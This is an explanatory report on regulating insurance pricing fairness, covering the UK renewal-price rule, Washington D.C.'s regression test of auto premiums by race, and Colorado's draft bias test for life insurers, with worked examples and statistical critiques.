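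Direct Line, a large insurer, admitted that it had miscalculated the equivalent new business price for some customers. It agreed to review past renewals and compensate people, in what the FCA called the first formal voluntary requirement under the pricing rules. The company expected to pay about £30 million, according to The Independent's *Direct Line to pay out £30m to customers overcharged*. An official who reviewed only a model's design might well miss this kind of fault, because it lies in how the firm implements the design.

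The economists also asked firms what compliance had cost. Six small firms and five large ones answered, and the table compares their average costs with the FCA's forecast.

| Average cost per firm | Small firms: reported | Small firms: forecast | Large firms: reported | Large firms: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | £5.0m | £2.2m | £6.3m | £9.4m |
| Each year | £0.8m | £0.3m | £1.2m | £0.7m |

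Answering was voluntary, and firms with high costs may have been more willing to reply. Small firms reported spending an average of £199,000 a year on the pricing rule and £586,000 on the product governance rules, against a forecast of £80,000 for the latter. The pricing rule, which is the outcome rule, was therefore cheaper to keep running, at least for these firms.

### Did insurers cut cover instead?

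A firm that cannot charge loyal customers more can instead give them less for the same price. During the FCA's consultation, some respondents predicted that insurers would reduce cover or charge more for extras, and others listed "hollowing out" among the ways to avoid the rule. Later evidence gave these concerns some support. Go.Compare, a price comparison website, reported that the number of "essentials" car policies, which are cheaper and cover less, had almost tripled since January 2022.

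Chan and colleagues used their records to check whether insurers had reduced the quality of cover. They found no significant change in how often insurers included seven common features of home policies, such as boiler cover, and seven of motor policies, such as a hire car. Average payouts held steady until 2023, but many later claims were still unsettled. Home insurers raised the maximum they would pay, especially for long-standing customers, but motor insurers increased the compulsory excess, the part of a claim that the customer must pay. The economists called the overall evidence on quality inconclusive.

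The sample was also poorly suited to finding a move towards essentials policies. A quarter of the firms sold none up to 2024, and two others had sold them before the ban. Household budgets were tight in those years, so many customers may have wanted cheaper insurance anyway.

Insurers can also use essentials policies to charge existing customers more than new ones and still pass the test. An insurer can launch a cheap "Bronze" policy to attract new customers and rename its existing policy "Silver" without changing its price. Each Silver customer then pays no more than a new Silver customer would. Insurers with several brands can do something similar, which the evaluation calls brand cycling. Suppose an insurer sells Brand A for £300 until it has many customers, then raises Brand A's price to £420 for everyone and starts selling Brand B for £300. Brand A's renewals all pass the test, because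 a new Brand A customer would also pay £420.

The closed-book rules limit this tactic only once Brand A has nearly stopped selling to new customers. A product that has been on sale for at least five years counts as closed if new customers hold no more than 7.5 percent of its policies, unless it sells more than 10,000 new policies a year. The FCA judges this tactic case by case, since a firm may have good commercial reasons for launching a cheaper product.

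### What the comparison leaves out

Helen's £420 renewal complied with the rule even though it was 20 percent more than she had paid the year before. The rule only stops her insurer from charging her more than it would charge a new customer, so an insurer that overcharges everybody passes. Some respondents had asked for a cap on increases, but the FCA thought its package was sufficient without one. Between 2022 and 2023, UK loss ratios fell from 64 to 56 percent for motor and from 50 to 45 percent for home. The renewal test could not have detected this fall, whatever its cause. Chan and colleagues attribute it to wider market conditions.

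The rule also permits some pricing by willingness to pay. Customers who care less about price when they first buy are more likely to renew, so if an insurer earns a higher margin on them from the start, its long-standing customers will be more profitable on average. The FCA's supervisors accept this as a valid explanation for margins that rise with tenure. But the FCA expects insurers to notify it if they plan to use a pricing factor that merely stands in for tenure. The duty to offer fair value may also limit how far margins can differ.

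The comparison also does not show how prices differ between groups of people. If an insurer charges customers in Helen's neighbourhood too much for their risk, her renewal price and her new-customer price both include the overcharge, so they still match. Chan and colleagues could not say whether the people who gained from the ban were vulnerable customers who had struggled to shop around or wealthy ones who had not bothered. Some consultation respondents pointed out that pricing factors can correlate with race, and some wanted the FCA to monitor prices by race. The FCA replied that firms must make sure their data does not discriminate unlawfully, and that it was exploring a study of whether insurers' profit margins vary with the racial make-up of local areas.

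## Washington, D.C.'s test of auto premiums by race

The insurance regulator in Washington, D.C., the Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB), designed a test of whether car insurance prices differed by race, which the UK's renewal test could not show. DISB ran the test on prices it had already approved. Its actuaries check every car insurance rate in the city against the usual three-part standard. DISB had also examined particular insurers' pricing models earlier. In its *Report on Market Conduct Examination*, it concluded that those models were "working as intended" and contained no factor that would directly introduce bias, but it could not determine whether they were unintentionally biased.

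Neither check used data on customers' race, so neither could have revealed a gap like Larkfield's. The insurers had apparently not looked for one either. None of their answers to DISB's written questions described checking whether a rating factor was correlated with race before using it.

DISB had wanted since 2020 to examine insurers' use of credit scores, education, occupation, home ownership and marital status, but could not find the data, so it collected its own with help from O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). It asked insurers for their quotes, premiums and claims, but not for their models' variables or weights. DISB promised on its project page, *Initiative to Evaluate Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, that the results would not decide any rate filing, because the tests were new. It also promised not to publish any single company's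 data. It released a draft report in May 2024 and the final version that November.

### A definition with three blanks

DISB defines premiums as "racially equitable" if the difference between racial groups' average premiums is small enough after accounting for allowed factors. It put brackets around "the difference", "small enough" and "allowed factors" to mark them as choices a regulator has to make.

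To measure the difference, DISB chose linear regression. For each policy *i*, the premium *P* depends on the policyholder's race and on a set of allowed factors *x*:

$$P_i=\alpha+\beta_1\,\text{API}_i+\beta_2\,\text{Black}_i+\beta_3\,\text{Hispanic}_i+\gamma\cdot x_i+\varepsilon_i$$

API stands for Asian and Pacific Islander, and white drivers are the baseline. With no allowed factors in the equation, *β₂* is the difference between Black and white drivers' average premiums. When those factors are included, it is roughly how much more a Black driver pays than a white driver with the same age, driving record and so on. Because insurers usually build a price by multiplying factors together, ORCAA also ran the regressions on the logarithm of the premium, and the results were substantially the same.

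DISB did not specify how small a gap would be acceptable. It suggested some thresholds for later, such as the D.C. median gap, above which insurers would have to act, or a limit that tightens each year.

Choosing which factors to allow required the most judgement. DISB allows a factor if it has a "rational explanation", an NAIC white paper's term for a plausible account, clear to an ordinary consumer, of how the factor contributes to losses. The account does not have to prove cause, but this standard is stricter than Colorado's rate statute, which accepts a probable effect on losses with no explanation. DISB also allows factors it does not expect to correlate strongly with race, such as gender. For factors that predict claims but also correlate with race, it proposed a "balancing test" to decide whether a factor's value in predicting claims outweighs its role as a stand-in for race. DISB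 had not designed that test in 2024, so no factor entered the analysis on that basis.

An executive of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), an insurers' trade group, told Congress that studies connect credit scores to hard braking and hard acceleration. DISB answered that it would allow data on hard braking itself, which has an obvious link to crashes, but that an insurer using a proxy for it, such as a credit score, should have to consider a balancing test.

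### The premium gap

The data came from 23 insurers and covered 2019 to 2021. DISB (2024) said in its letter introducing the draft that these were all the companies, however small, that sold private car insurance in the District during that period. The main analysis used only policies with one car and one driver, which make up 64 percent of the District's car policies and 54 percent of premiums. ORCAA inferred race with BIFSG and gave each policyholder the single most likely label, so any errors in that method affect all the figures by race.

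| Inferred race | Average yearly premium | Multiple of white drivers' premium |
|---|---|---|
| White | $705 | 1.00 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | $722 | 1.02 |
| Hispanic | $849 | 1.20 |
| Black | $1,031 | 1.46 |

Black drivers paid $326 more than white drivers on average. Accounting for the driver's age, the driving record, the car's age and a fourth factor (listed as sex in one part of the report and payment type in another) reduced the gap to $295. Adding marital status, coverage limits, policy year, whether the car was new and any earlier lapse in coverage reduced it to $271. The allowed factors explained $55, about a sixth of the gap.

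This list could be criticized as too long or too short. DISB itself had named marital status as a possible proxy for race, and consumer advocates see a lapse in coverage more as a sign of low income than of bad driving. A stricter regulator would have left both out and might have reported a larger gap. Insurers would have added credit scores and discounts, which would probably have shrunk the gap.

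Insurers' formulas fully determine each price and do not include race, so DISB reasoned that the remaining gap must come from other characteristics that differ between the groups on average. The District has long banned pricing by territory, so higher prices in some neighbourhoods could not have caused the gap. DISB suspected credit-based insurance scores and discounts for owning a home, having a degree, buying several policies or paying the whole premium in advance. It saw no rational explanation for why these factors predict accidents.

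Some of the gap may also come from where people buy. Agents gave lower quotes than other sales channels, and the racial gap in their quotes was smaller, but Black consumers were less likely to use an agent. DISB pooled data from all the insurers, so a gap could appear even if every company charged its Black and white customers the same, as long as Black drivers bought more often from expensive companies.

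### Why the loss ratios point the other way

DISB also compared premiums with claims, but only for 237,595 policies written in 2019 and 2020, because it could not match some insurers' claims records to premiums and many claims on later policies had not yet fully developed.

| Linked policies | White drivers | Black drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average premium | $709.96 | $1,024.42 | +$314.46 |
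| Average claims paid | $256.49 | $611.54 | +$355.05 |
| Loss ratio | 0.36 | 0.60 | |
| Premium left after claims | $453.47 | $412.88 | −$40.59 |

Black drivers paid 1.44 times as much as white drivers, but their claims cost 2.38 times as much. Judged by loss ratios, white drivers therefore got worse value than Black drivers. The loss ratio was 0.43 for Hispanic drivers and 0.38 for Asian and Pacific Islander drivers.

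The two results conflict because claims are not an allowed factor in the regression. If DISB had allowed them, and had accepted that each extra dollar of expected claims justifies an extra dollar of premium, the $355 of extra claims would have more than offset the $314 gap in the linked policies, leaving a $41 gap in Black drivers' favour.

The size of the difference in Black drivers' favour depends on how insurers' costs other than claims vary with the premium. If every policy costs the same to sell and run, insurers should have the same amount left after claims from each driver, and Black drivers paid about $41 too little. If those costs rise in proportion to the premium, the two groups should have the same loss ratio, and Black drivers would have had to pay $1,693, or $668 more than they did. Real expenses are a mixture of the two, so the loss ratios alone probably exaggerate the difference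 in value, but it is in Black drivers' favour in both calculations.

A regulator who relies on the adjusted gap treats any difference as suspect until an acceptable factor explains it, and assumes that the list of allowed factors covers every legitimate difference in risk. A regulator who relies on loss ratios assumes that paid claims measure risk, and that an insurer may charge for higher risk whatever its cause. DISB doubted that paid claims reflect risk alone. Wealthier drivers can pay for small repairs without filing a claim, and they are more likely to have off-street parking and well-kept roads. The parking and roads affect the actual cost of insuring a driver but have nothing to do with how well the person drives.

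A group's loss ratio can also hide unfairness within the group. If half the drivers in a group cost an insurer $200 a year each, the other half cost $1,000, and the insurer charges all of them $1,000, the group's loss ratio is 0.60, the same as for Black drivers in D.C. Yet the lower-cost half pay five times what they cost. A high loss ratio therefore cannot show that credit scores or discounts sort drivers correctly.

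No pricing model can satisfy both standards when groups' average claims differ. *Potential Unintended Impacts of Bias Mitigation in a Competitive Insurance Market* (2025), a research paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society, describes this as a tension between demographic parity (equal average predictions for each group) and error parity (equally accurate predictions for each group). In D.C., equal average premiums would have pushed the loss ratios further apart.

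#### Claims as an explanation

DISB examined whether past claims could explain the premium gap. ORCAA matched 84,565 pairs of consecutive policy periods for the same driver and found that each claim in one period was associated with a premium about $30 higher in the next. The increase was nearly the same for Black and white drivers. More than 80 percent of drivers in every racial group had no claims at all, so DISB concluded that these increases could explain very little of the $271 gap.

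That is probably right about surcharges after a claim. But insurers also set prices using characteristics that predict claims, and the data suggest that the prices contained information about future claims, since customers who went on to file more claims had already been paying more.

In the same analysis, Black drivers' next premium was $35 higher than white drivers' after accounting for the previous premium and claims, a difference DISB called a "Black penalty". Most of this may be the old gap continuing. The fitted equation carries forward only about 91 cents of each dollar of the previous premium, so an unchanged $326 gap would by itself produce a difference of about $31.

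### Gaps in the evidence

The most serious omission is the credit score. DISB collected neither credit scores nor data on the discounts it suspected of contributing to the $271, so it could name likely causes but not measure their effects. It also lacked the value, make and model of each car, and expensive cars cost more to repair. Because insurers code driving records differently, DISB sorted them into three categories, one of which includes both drivers with one minor violation and drivers with three at-fault accidents.

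The claims data also have weaknesses. DISB wanted claims from the three years before each policy but had only claims from the same years as the premiums, and it could not follow drivers who changed insurers. About 85 percent of drivers had no claims, while a few had very large ones, so a few bad crashes can change a group's average. Neither DISB nor ORCAA audited the data the insurers sent.

There was also no threshold, so no insurer could pass or fail. Like Larkfield's regulator, DISB had measured a gap but had no rule limiting it.

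### How insurers, advocates and actuaries read the results

Insurers took the loss figures as vindication. APCIA said that insurers "base rates on risk, not race", and that every group with higher premiums also had more accidents, more claims and higher losses, according to the trade publication Carrier Management (2024). The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) criticised the study's "flawed methodology" but argued that the study still did not support a finding of unfair discrimination. The insurers have the better argument under the traditional standard, since nothing in the loss ratios suggests that Black drivers as a group paid more than they cost. Their argument has little bearing on the individual factors, because DISB had tested none of the disputed ones.

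The Consumer Federation of America wrote in its *Comments on Report on Market Conduct Examination* (2024) that DISB had found "clear evidence of unintentional bias", although DISB had written only that there "may be" such bias. The federation blamed credit scores above all. Its survey of D.C. prices for drivers with clean records found average premiums of $557 for those with excellent credit, $854 for fair credit and $1,306 for poor credit.

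A rough calculation suggests that credit could explain a good part of the gap, but perhaps not most of it. The federation reports that 21.3 percent of Black consumers and 5.4 percent of white consumers, apparently nationwide, have credit scores below 620. If those people pay the poor-credit price and everyone else pays the excellent-credit price, the 16-percentage-point difference adds about $120 to Black drivers' average premium, less than half of the $271 gap. Differences among people with middling scores would add more. This doesn't settle whether credit scores predict claims well enough to justify the extra charge. The federation did not dispute that Black drivers' claims cost more, but it asked DISB to find out why and suggested that poorly maintained roads in Black neighbourhoods might be one reason.

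The American Academy of Actuaries commented on the draft in a letter, *Report on Market Conduct Examination* (2024). It objected that DISB had not defined "harm" or "bias", and that a higher average premium for one group is not in itself harm in law or in actuarial practice. It listed factors that might explain more of the gap, including deductibles, yearly mileage, type of vehicle and whether the customer bought full or liability-only cover. It also pointed out that insurers usually add a surcharge for each accident or conviction, so grouping drivers into three broad categories by driving record could understate how much of the gap driving explains.

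The Academy also cautioned insurers against drawing broad conclusions about which groups are more profitable unless the premium and loss data are well aligned. The draft had called its allowed factors "causal", and the Academy proposed "explanatory" because few rating variables cause accidents. DISB used "explanatory" in the final report but still set no standard for harm.

### The proposed balancing test

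DISB said in its press release for the final report, *DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking Reveals Findings of Study* (2024), that it would develop the balancing test and study the difference in claims. It published a proposed test in January 2026. Legal Aid DC, a legal services group, described the proposal in its comments (2026) as three "sieves". One lets a factor through if it has a rational explanation, as a driving record does. Another lets through certain factors that insurers have used historically. The remaining sieve is the balancing test.

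The test gives each factor a score, as NAMIC's *Draft Initiative to Evaluate Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* (2026) describes it:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{information about risk that the factor adds}}{\text{amount of the premium gap that the factor explains}}$$

A high score means that a factor improves predictions a lot while accounting for little of the racial gap. If a factor has a rational explanation, the part of the gap it explains counts as justified, but in the balancing test that part counts against the factor. Deciding which sieve a factor belongs in may therefore matter more than calculating its score. Even driving records are not a simple case, since DISB acknowledged that Black and Hispanic drivers' higher rate of infractions might reflect enforcement instead of driving.

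NAMIC asked DISB to withdraw the test or revise it substantially. Its best technical objection is that the score depends on the order in which the regulator adds factors, because factors overlap. In a hypothetical example, credit score alone adds 6 points of predictive power and explains $120 of the gap, home ownership alone adds 3 points and explains $90, and the two together add 7 points and explain $150.

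| Order of testing | Credit score | Home ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score first | 6 ÷ 120 = 0.050 | 1 ÷ 30 = 0.033 |
| Home ownership first | 4 ÷ 60 = 0.067 | 3 ÷ 90 = 0.033 |

If the passing score were 0.06, insurers could use credit scores only if DISB happened to test home ownership first. A regulator could keep the order of testing from affecting the result by averaging over every possible order, or by always measuring what a factor adds to a full model, but it would have to choose a method and publish it. NAMIC complained that the proposal did not specify the passing score, the exact measure of the gap or the method for inferring race.

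In *Automobile Insurance Balancing Test* (May 2026), the American Academy of Actuaries suggested dropping the ratio. It argued that a fixed threshold would be hard to justify because the numerator and denominator measure different things. The Academy preferred that DISB weigh predictive value against disproportionate impact by judgement, run the tests itself on industry-wide data, and say in advance what would count as success, such as a smaller premium gap or more affordable cover. This approach would avoid false precision, but insurers would find it harder to predict whether a factor will pass.

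The Academy also warned about adverse selection. If DISB bans a factor that predicts claims, insurers with many high-risk customers may have to raise prices for everyone, and their low-risk customers can then leave for a competitor with fewer high-risk customers. Insurers might also use the banned factor, or something similar, to decide whom to advertise to.

The actuaries and Legal Aid DC largely agree that historical factors should not be exempt. The Academy wants DISB to evaluate every variable because exemptions invite lobbying. Legal Aid DC argues that a factor's long use proves little, since redlining, the practice of denying services to Black neighbourhoods, lasted for decades and produced plenty of data. It also wants insurers to show that no less discriminatory factor would predict claims about as well, and the law to ban some factors outright, including credit information and home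 ownership. The balancing test was still a proposal when Legal Aid DC sent these comments in July 2026.

### A second request for data

DISB has also begun to look into why Black drivers' claims cost more. In February 2026 it published a draft request for claims data from the District's ten largest car insurers, covering accidents from 2022 to 2024. According to NAMIC's *Draft Private Passenger Auto Claims and Policy Data Call* (2026), the aim is to compare claims by race, including their size, denial rates and settlement times, and to check whether claims are linked to road conditions.

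The draft appeared to ask only for policies that had claims. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Data Call* (2026) notes that DISB could not calculate from these data how often drivers have claims. If 50 Black drivers and 50 white drivers in the file had crashes, for example, DISB could not say whose risk was higher without knowing how many drivers of each race the insurers covered. The Academy also recommended police records, because insurers never hear about many accidents that drivers settle between themselves.

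The draft did not ask for premiums or credit scores either, so DISB could not use the new data to calculate loss ratios or find out how much of the $271 comes from credit. NAMIC asked DISB to add both. It also asked DISB to protect customers' privacy by replacing their names and addresses with coded identifiers and approximate locations. BIFSG requires names, so the insurers, or someone else with access to the names, would have to infer each customer's race before sending the data.

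## Colorado's draft bias test for life insurers

In September 2023, Colorado's insurance regulator, the Division of Insurance, drafted a bias test for life insurers with a numerical threshold for an acceptable racial gap. Washington, D.C., had measured a gap in premiums without deciding how large a gap it would accept. The Colorado draft also included a fixed list of allowed factors and a method for finding the variable behind a gap. As of June 2026, the Division had not adopted the test. Colorado insurers instead follow a governance regulation that the Division designed to work alongside the test.

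### The 2021 law

Both the regulation and the draft test come from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021). The law bans unfair discrimination based on race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression. It covers marketing, pricing, claims handling and underwriting (deciding whom to insure and at what price). It mainly targets external consumer data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits, home ownership and court records, along with the models that use them.

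Under the law, an insurer discriminates unfairly if it uses data or a model that correlates with a protected characteristic, this use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the protected group, and that outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs. The last condition keeps part of the traditional standard, because a group can pay more without a breach if its higher prices reasonably reflect higher costs. The legislators did not define "reasonable".

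Colorado's legislators left the details to the insurance commissioner, who must write rules for each type of insurance after consulting insurers and consumers. The rules must give insurers a way to show, as far as practicable, that they have tested their external data and models for unfair discrimination. The rules must also require a risk management framework and an officer's attestation that it works. An insurer that finds a problem gets a reasonable period to fix it.

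Insurers do not have to collect data on customers' race. The documents they give the Division are confidential, and customers cannot obtain them for private lawsuits. The commissioner can publish data from them only in aggregated or anonymous form unless the insurer consents to further disclosure. The public may therefore never learn which companies failed a test, even if Colorado adopts one.

### Regulation 10-1-1

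The governance rules took effect for life insurers on 14 November 2023. The Division adopted an expanded version on 20 August 2025, according to Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), and it has applied to private car insurers and health plans since 15 October 2025.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires an insurer that uses external consumer data to have a framework overseen by its board or a board committee. The insurer must set up a group with members from departments such as legal, actuarial and data science. It must keep an inventory of every external data source and model, explain any material change to that inventory, and watch for drift, where a model becomes less accurate as conditions change. It remains responsible for meeting the rules when it buys a model from a supplier. It must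 also give customers who receive an adverse decision enough information to do something about it.

Each year the insurer sends the Division a report of no more than ten pages, with an officer's attestation that the company complies. An insurer that cannot attest to compliance must file a plan for correcting the problem. An insurer that uses no external data must attest to that instead.

The regulation is narrower than the law because the framework only has to address discrimination by race. Insurers must remedy unfair discrimination if they detect it through "quantitative testing requirements established by the Division", but the Division has established none. If Larkfield sold car insurance in Colorado, it could truthfully attest to compliance while its $180 gap remained. The Division could still investigate Larkfield under the law's general ban, but it would have no agreed measurement to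 prove a breach.

### The draft test, step by step

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would require life insurers that use external data in underwriting to test their decisions for bias every year. The first reports would have been due by 1 April 2024. The Division released the draft on 27 September 2023 and took comments until 26 October, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023).

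Suppose a fictional company, Tamarack Life, adopted an underwriting model in 2021 that combines medical information with three external variables: a mortality score based on credit history, home ownership, and whether the applicant holds a professional licence. By the end of 2023, Tamarack had used it on 39,120 applications.

Tamarack starts by estimating each applicant's race with BIFSG, using the same four categories as D.C. did: white, Black, Hispanic and API. The company then fits a logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to its approval decisions. If *q* is the probability that Tamarack approves applicant *i*,

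$$\log\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}=\alpha+\beta_1\,\text{Black}_i+\beta_2\,\text{Hispanic}_i+\beta_3\,\text{API}_i+\gamma\cdot x_i$$

The allowed factors *x* are the type of policy, the amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. Tamarack converts each *β* into the difference between a group's approval rate and that of white applicants. A difference leads to further testing only if it is at least five percentage points and statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.05. This means that a difference this large would appear less than 5 percent of the time if there were no real difference.

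| Estimated race | Applicants | Approval rate compared with white applicants | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 30,000 | baseline | | |
| Black | 4,000 | −6.2 points | below 0.001 | Further testing |
| Hispanic | 5,000 | −3.1 points | below 0.001 | Stop: gap below 5 points |
| API | 120 | −5.4 points | 0.10 | Stop: not significant |

The allowed factors do not include health, although life insurers rely heavily on medical information. Some of the 6.2 points could reflect differences in applicants' health, and this step cannot separate those differences from the effect of the external data. The test includes medical factors only later, when the insurer looks for the variable responsible.

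Next, Tamarack tests its prices, using ordinary linear regression to compare yearly premiums per $1,000 of cover while controlling for the same allowed factors. Its average rate is $1.50, so the draft's 5 percent limit is 7.5 cents. Black policyholders pay 6 cents more than white ones, which is statistically significant but only 4 percent of the average, so Tamarack passes. The draft's wording could also mean that the insurer should compare each group's average rate with the average for all policies, without controlling for the allowed factors.

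Tamarack must test its external variables because the approval gap for Black applicants was too large. It runs the approval regression once with every variable in its model, including the medical ones, and again with estimated race added.

| External variable | Coefficient without race | Coefficient with race | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-based mortality score | 0.310 | 0.302 | −0.008 |
| Home ownership | 0.120 | 0.085 | −0.035 |
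| Professional licence | 0.040 | 0.041 | +0.001 |

All three coefficients changed, so under the draft Tamarack must treat all three variables, and the model that uses them, as unfairly discriminatory. The insurer must immediately take reasonable steps to fix the problem, then test again to show that the fix worked.

### Why any change is too strict a standard

The comparison is a sensible way to check whether a variable is partly standing in for race. If home ownership predicts approval partly because white applicants are more likely to own homes, adding race to the regression should reduce its estimated effect. The Federal Trade Commission's study of credit scores used the same comparison, but Colorado's draft would fail a variable for any change at all.

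Some change is almost certain. In a linear regression, the change in a variable's coefficient when race enters is exactly

$$\hat\phi-\hat\phi'=\hat\kappa\,\hat\delta$$

Here *φ* and *φ′* are the variable's coefficients without and with race, *κ* is the coefficient on race, and *δ* measures how strongly the variable predicts race after accounting for the other factors. The change is zero only if *κ* or *δ* is exactly zero, which almost never happens in real data, even for a harmless variable. Suppose Black policyholders pay 2 cents more per $1,000 in the full regression, and homeowners are 10 percentage points less likely to be Black. The coefficient on home ownership then moves by 0.2 cents, or $1 a year on a $500,000 policy, and the insurer has to remedy it.

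The problem is worse with logistic regression, which the draft requires for approvals, because adding any characteristic that helps predict approval will usually change the other coefficients, even those of variables unrelated to it. The draft also ignores the direction of the change. Tamarack's licence variable failed even though it became slightly more predictive after race was added to the regression, which means race was not the source of its predictive power.

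The draft's most serious departure from the statute is that it never uses data on deaths or claims. The statute bans negative outcomes that exceed a reasonable correlation with losses and costs. A variable could predict mortality very well and still fail the test, because the regressions examine only how it relates to the insurer's decisions.

The premium version of this step can also miss an obvious proxy. Suppose an insurer charges $1.00 per $1,000 of cover, plus 80 cents for smokers and 20 cents for renters. A regression on smoking and renting reproduces these prices perfectly, so adding race leaves the coefficient on renting at 20 cents, and renting passes even if nearly every renter is Black. If the insurer instead multiplies the price by 1.8 for smokers and 1.2 for renters, a smoker who rents pays $2.16. An additive regression cannot match every price, so race may pick up some of the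 error and the coefficient on renting may change. The two insurers treat renters in much the same way, but only the one that multiplies is likely to fail. The Federal Trade Commission's study avoided this problem because it modelled claims, which no formula predicts perfectly.

### When the race labels are wrong

An insurer has to estimate race before running any of these regressions, and errors in those estimates carry through the rest of the test. Xin and colleagues measured such errors among 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race when they registered. They assigned each voter the single most likely race under BIFSG and compared it with the race the voter had reported.

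| | Voters BIFSG labelled Black | Voters BIFSG labelled white |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 379,681 | 1,307,952 |
| Reported being Black | 280,480 (73.9%) | 140,072 (10.7%) |
| Reported being white | 82,036 (21.6%) | 1,126,267 (86.1%) |
| Other groups | 17,165 (4.5%) | 41,613 (3.2%) |

Suppose a life insurer approves Black applicants 6 points less often than everyone else, and its labels are wrong at the same rates. If the errors have nothing to do with who gets approved, the measured gap depends only on how many Black applicants are in each labelled group:

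$$6\times(0.739-0.107)\approx 3.8\text{ points}$$

The group labelled Black includes many white applicants, who raise its approval rate, and the group labelled white includes some Black applicants, who lower its rate. The insurer's true gap exceeds the draft's limit, but its measured gap is 3.8 points, so it passes. With these labels, the true gap would have to reach about 7.9 points before the insurer measured a gap of 5 points. By the same arithmetic, Tamarack's measured gap of 6.2 points would mean a true gap of about 9.8.

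Xin and colleagues show mathematically that this kind of mislabelling pulls each group's measured result towards the results of the people wrongly included in it. In most American markets those people are largely white, so the measured gap between groups shrinks. A regulator could correct for this if the labelling errors were unrelated to outcomes, but in the same study the two were related.

Xin and colleagues assigned each voter a car insurance premium based on ZIP code, age and gender, using quotes for a standard driver with a clean record and good credit. They then measured the gap between Black and white voters' monthly premiums, first using voters' self-reported race and then using the BIFSG labels.

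| Factors accounted for | Gap using reported race | Gap using BIFSG labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Age and gender | $2.55 | $3.26 |
| Age, gender, and local income, poverty and unemployment | $1.74 | $2.27 |

Here the labels made the gap larger, by 31 percent with all the adjustments. An insurer with a true premium gap of 4 percent and similar errors would measure a gap of about 5.2 percent and fail the test.

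The likely reason is that BIFSG tends to misassign people to the group that predominates where they live. For every 100 Black voters that a ZIP code had beyond its proportional share, BIFSG counted about 122, so the labelled groups were more segregated than the real ones. Premiums in this study also depended on ZIP code, so the labels linked Black voters to high-priced neighbourhoods more strongly than voters' own answers did.

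This effect may be weaker in life insurance if the insurer does not price by address, but it is unlikely to disappear because income, credit history and health also vary between neighbourhoods. An insurer that has only BIFSG labels cannot tell whether errors in those labels shrink or enlarge the gap, and the labels are not precise enough for a limit of exactly 5 percent. Xin and colleagues recommend using such tests to identify cases for closer study. They also suggest that a trusted third party could hold people's reported race and run the comparison without giving insurers the data.

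### Significance tests on fixed prices

Accurate race labels would not fix every problem with the test. Huang, an actuarial researcher, and Hooker, a statistician, both also worked on the study of race labels. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), they argue that the usual p-values are wrong for prices that come from a formula. The ordinary method treats a regression's errors as random noise with the same spread for every customer. That can be a fair approximation for something like crash costs, which depend partly on luck. But an insurer's formula always gives the same price for the same customer details, so the errors come entirely from the parts of the formula that the regression fails to capture, and they can be larger for some kinds of customers than for others.

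In the ordinary method, the uncertainty in the coefficients comes from the first expression below. Huang and Hooker recommend a version of the second, which statisticians call a sandwich estimator:

$$\hat\sigma^2(X^\top X)^{-1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad (X^\top X)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top \hat r_i^{\,2}\Big)(X^\top X)^{-1}$$

*X* is the table of customers' characteristics, *x* is one customer's row and *r* is that customer's error. The ordinary formula uses one average error size, *σ²*, for every customer. The sandwich formula uses each customer's own error, so it gives the right uncertainty when the regression fits some groups worse than others.

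Huang and Hooker calculated both ordinary and corrected standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in each estimate, using the prices that 34 car insurers in Illinois quoted for the same driver across 923 ZIP codes. The news organisation ProPublica had collected the prices for a 2017 investigation. The corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the ordinary ones, so ordinary p-values would have been too low for some companies and too high for others. An auditor could not have known which without calculating both kinds of standard error.

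In this case the correction did not change the findings on price gaps. After adjustments for a state measure of local claims costs and for location in Chicago, drivers in mostly non-white ZIP codes were quoted premiums $34 to $158 a year higher, depending on the company. At all 34 companies, the gap exceeded a limit of about $19, or 5 percent of the average premium. The result is weak evidence about any one insurer's fairness, because the claims measure was several years older than the quotes and combined every company's losses.

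The correction mattered far more for the comparison of coefficients with and without race. Auditors usually treat the two regressions as independent when they calculate the uncertainty in the change. But both regressions use the same prices, so their coefficients rise and fall together, and the usual formula greatly overstates that uncertainty. The corrected standard errors were 92 percent smaller on average. The change was significant at none of the 34 companies under the usual formula and at all of them under the corrected one.

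Huang and Hooker therefore add a minimum size. They flag a variable only if its coefficient changes significantly and by more than 10 percent, a threshold they describe as a judgement. Sixteen of the 34 companies met both conditions. Under this minimum, home ownership would be the only concern among Tamarack's variables, because its coefficient fell by 29 percent while the others changed by less than 3 percent. This rule seems much better than the draft's, although regulators would need to explain why they chose 10 percent.

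#### Pass, fail or insufficient information

Huang and Hooker also criticise the draft for requiring statistical significance to fail an insurer. With enough customers, almost any gap is significant, while a small insurer can have a large gap that isn't significant. The draft's five-point minimum already keeps insurers from failing over trivial gaps in large samples. But a small insurer can still pass because it has too little data, as Tamarack did with its API applicants.

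Their alternative comes from drug regulation, where a company must show that a generic medicine works nearly the same way as the original. An insurer would calculate a range of plausible values for its gap, usually a 90 percent confidence interval. It would pass only if the whole range fell within the limit, and fail if the whole range fell outside it. Any other result would be classed as "insufficient information".

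| Estimated race | Measured approval gap | 90% range | Result under the draft | Result under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.2 points | −7.2 to −5.2 | Further testing | Fail |
| Hispanic | −3.1 points | −4.0 to −2.2 | Stop | Pass |
| API | −5.4 points | −10.8 to 0.0 | Stop | Insufficient information |

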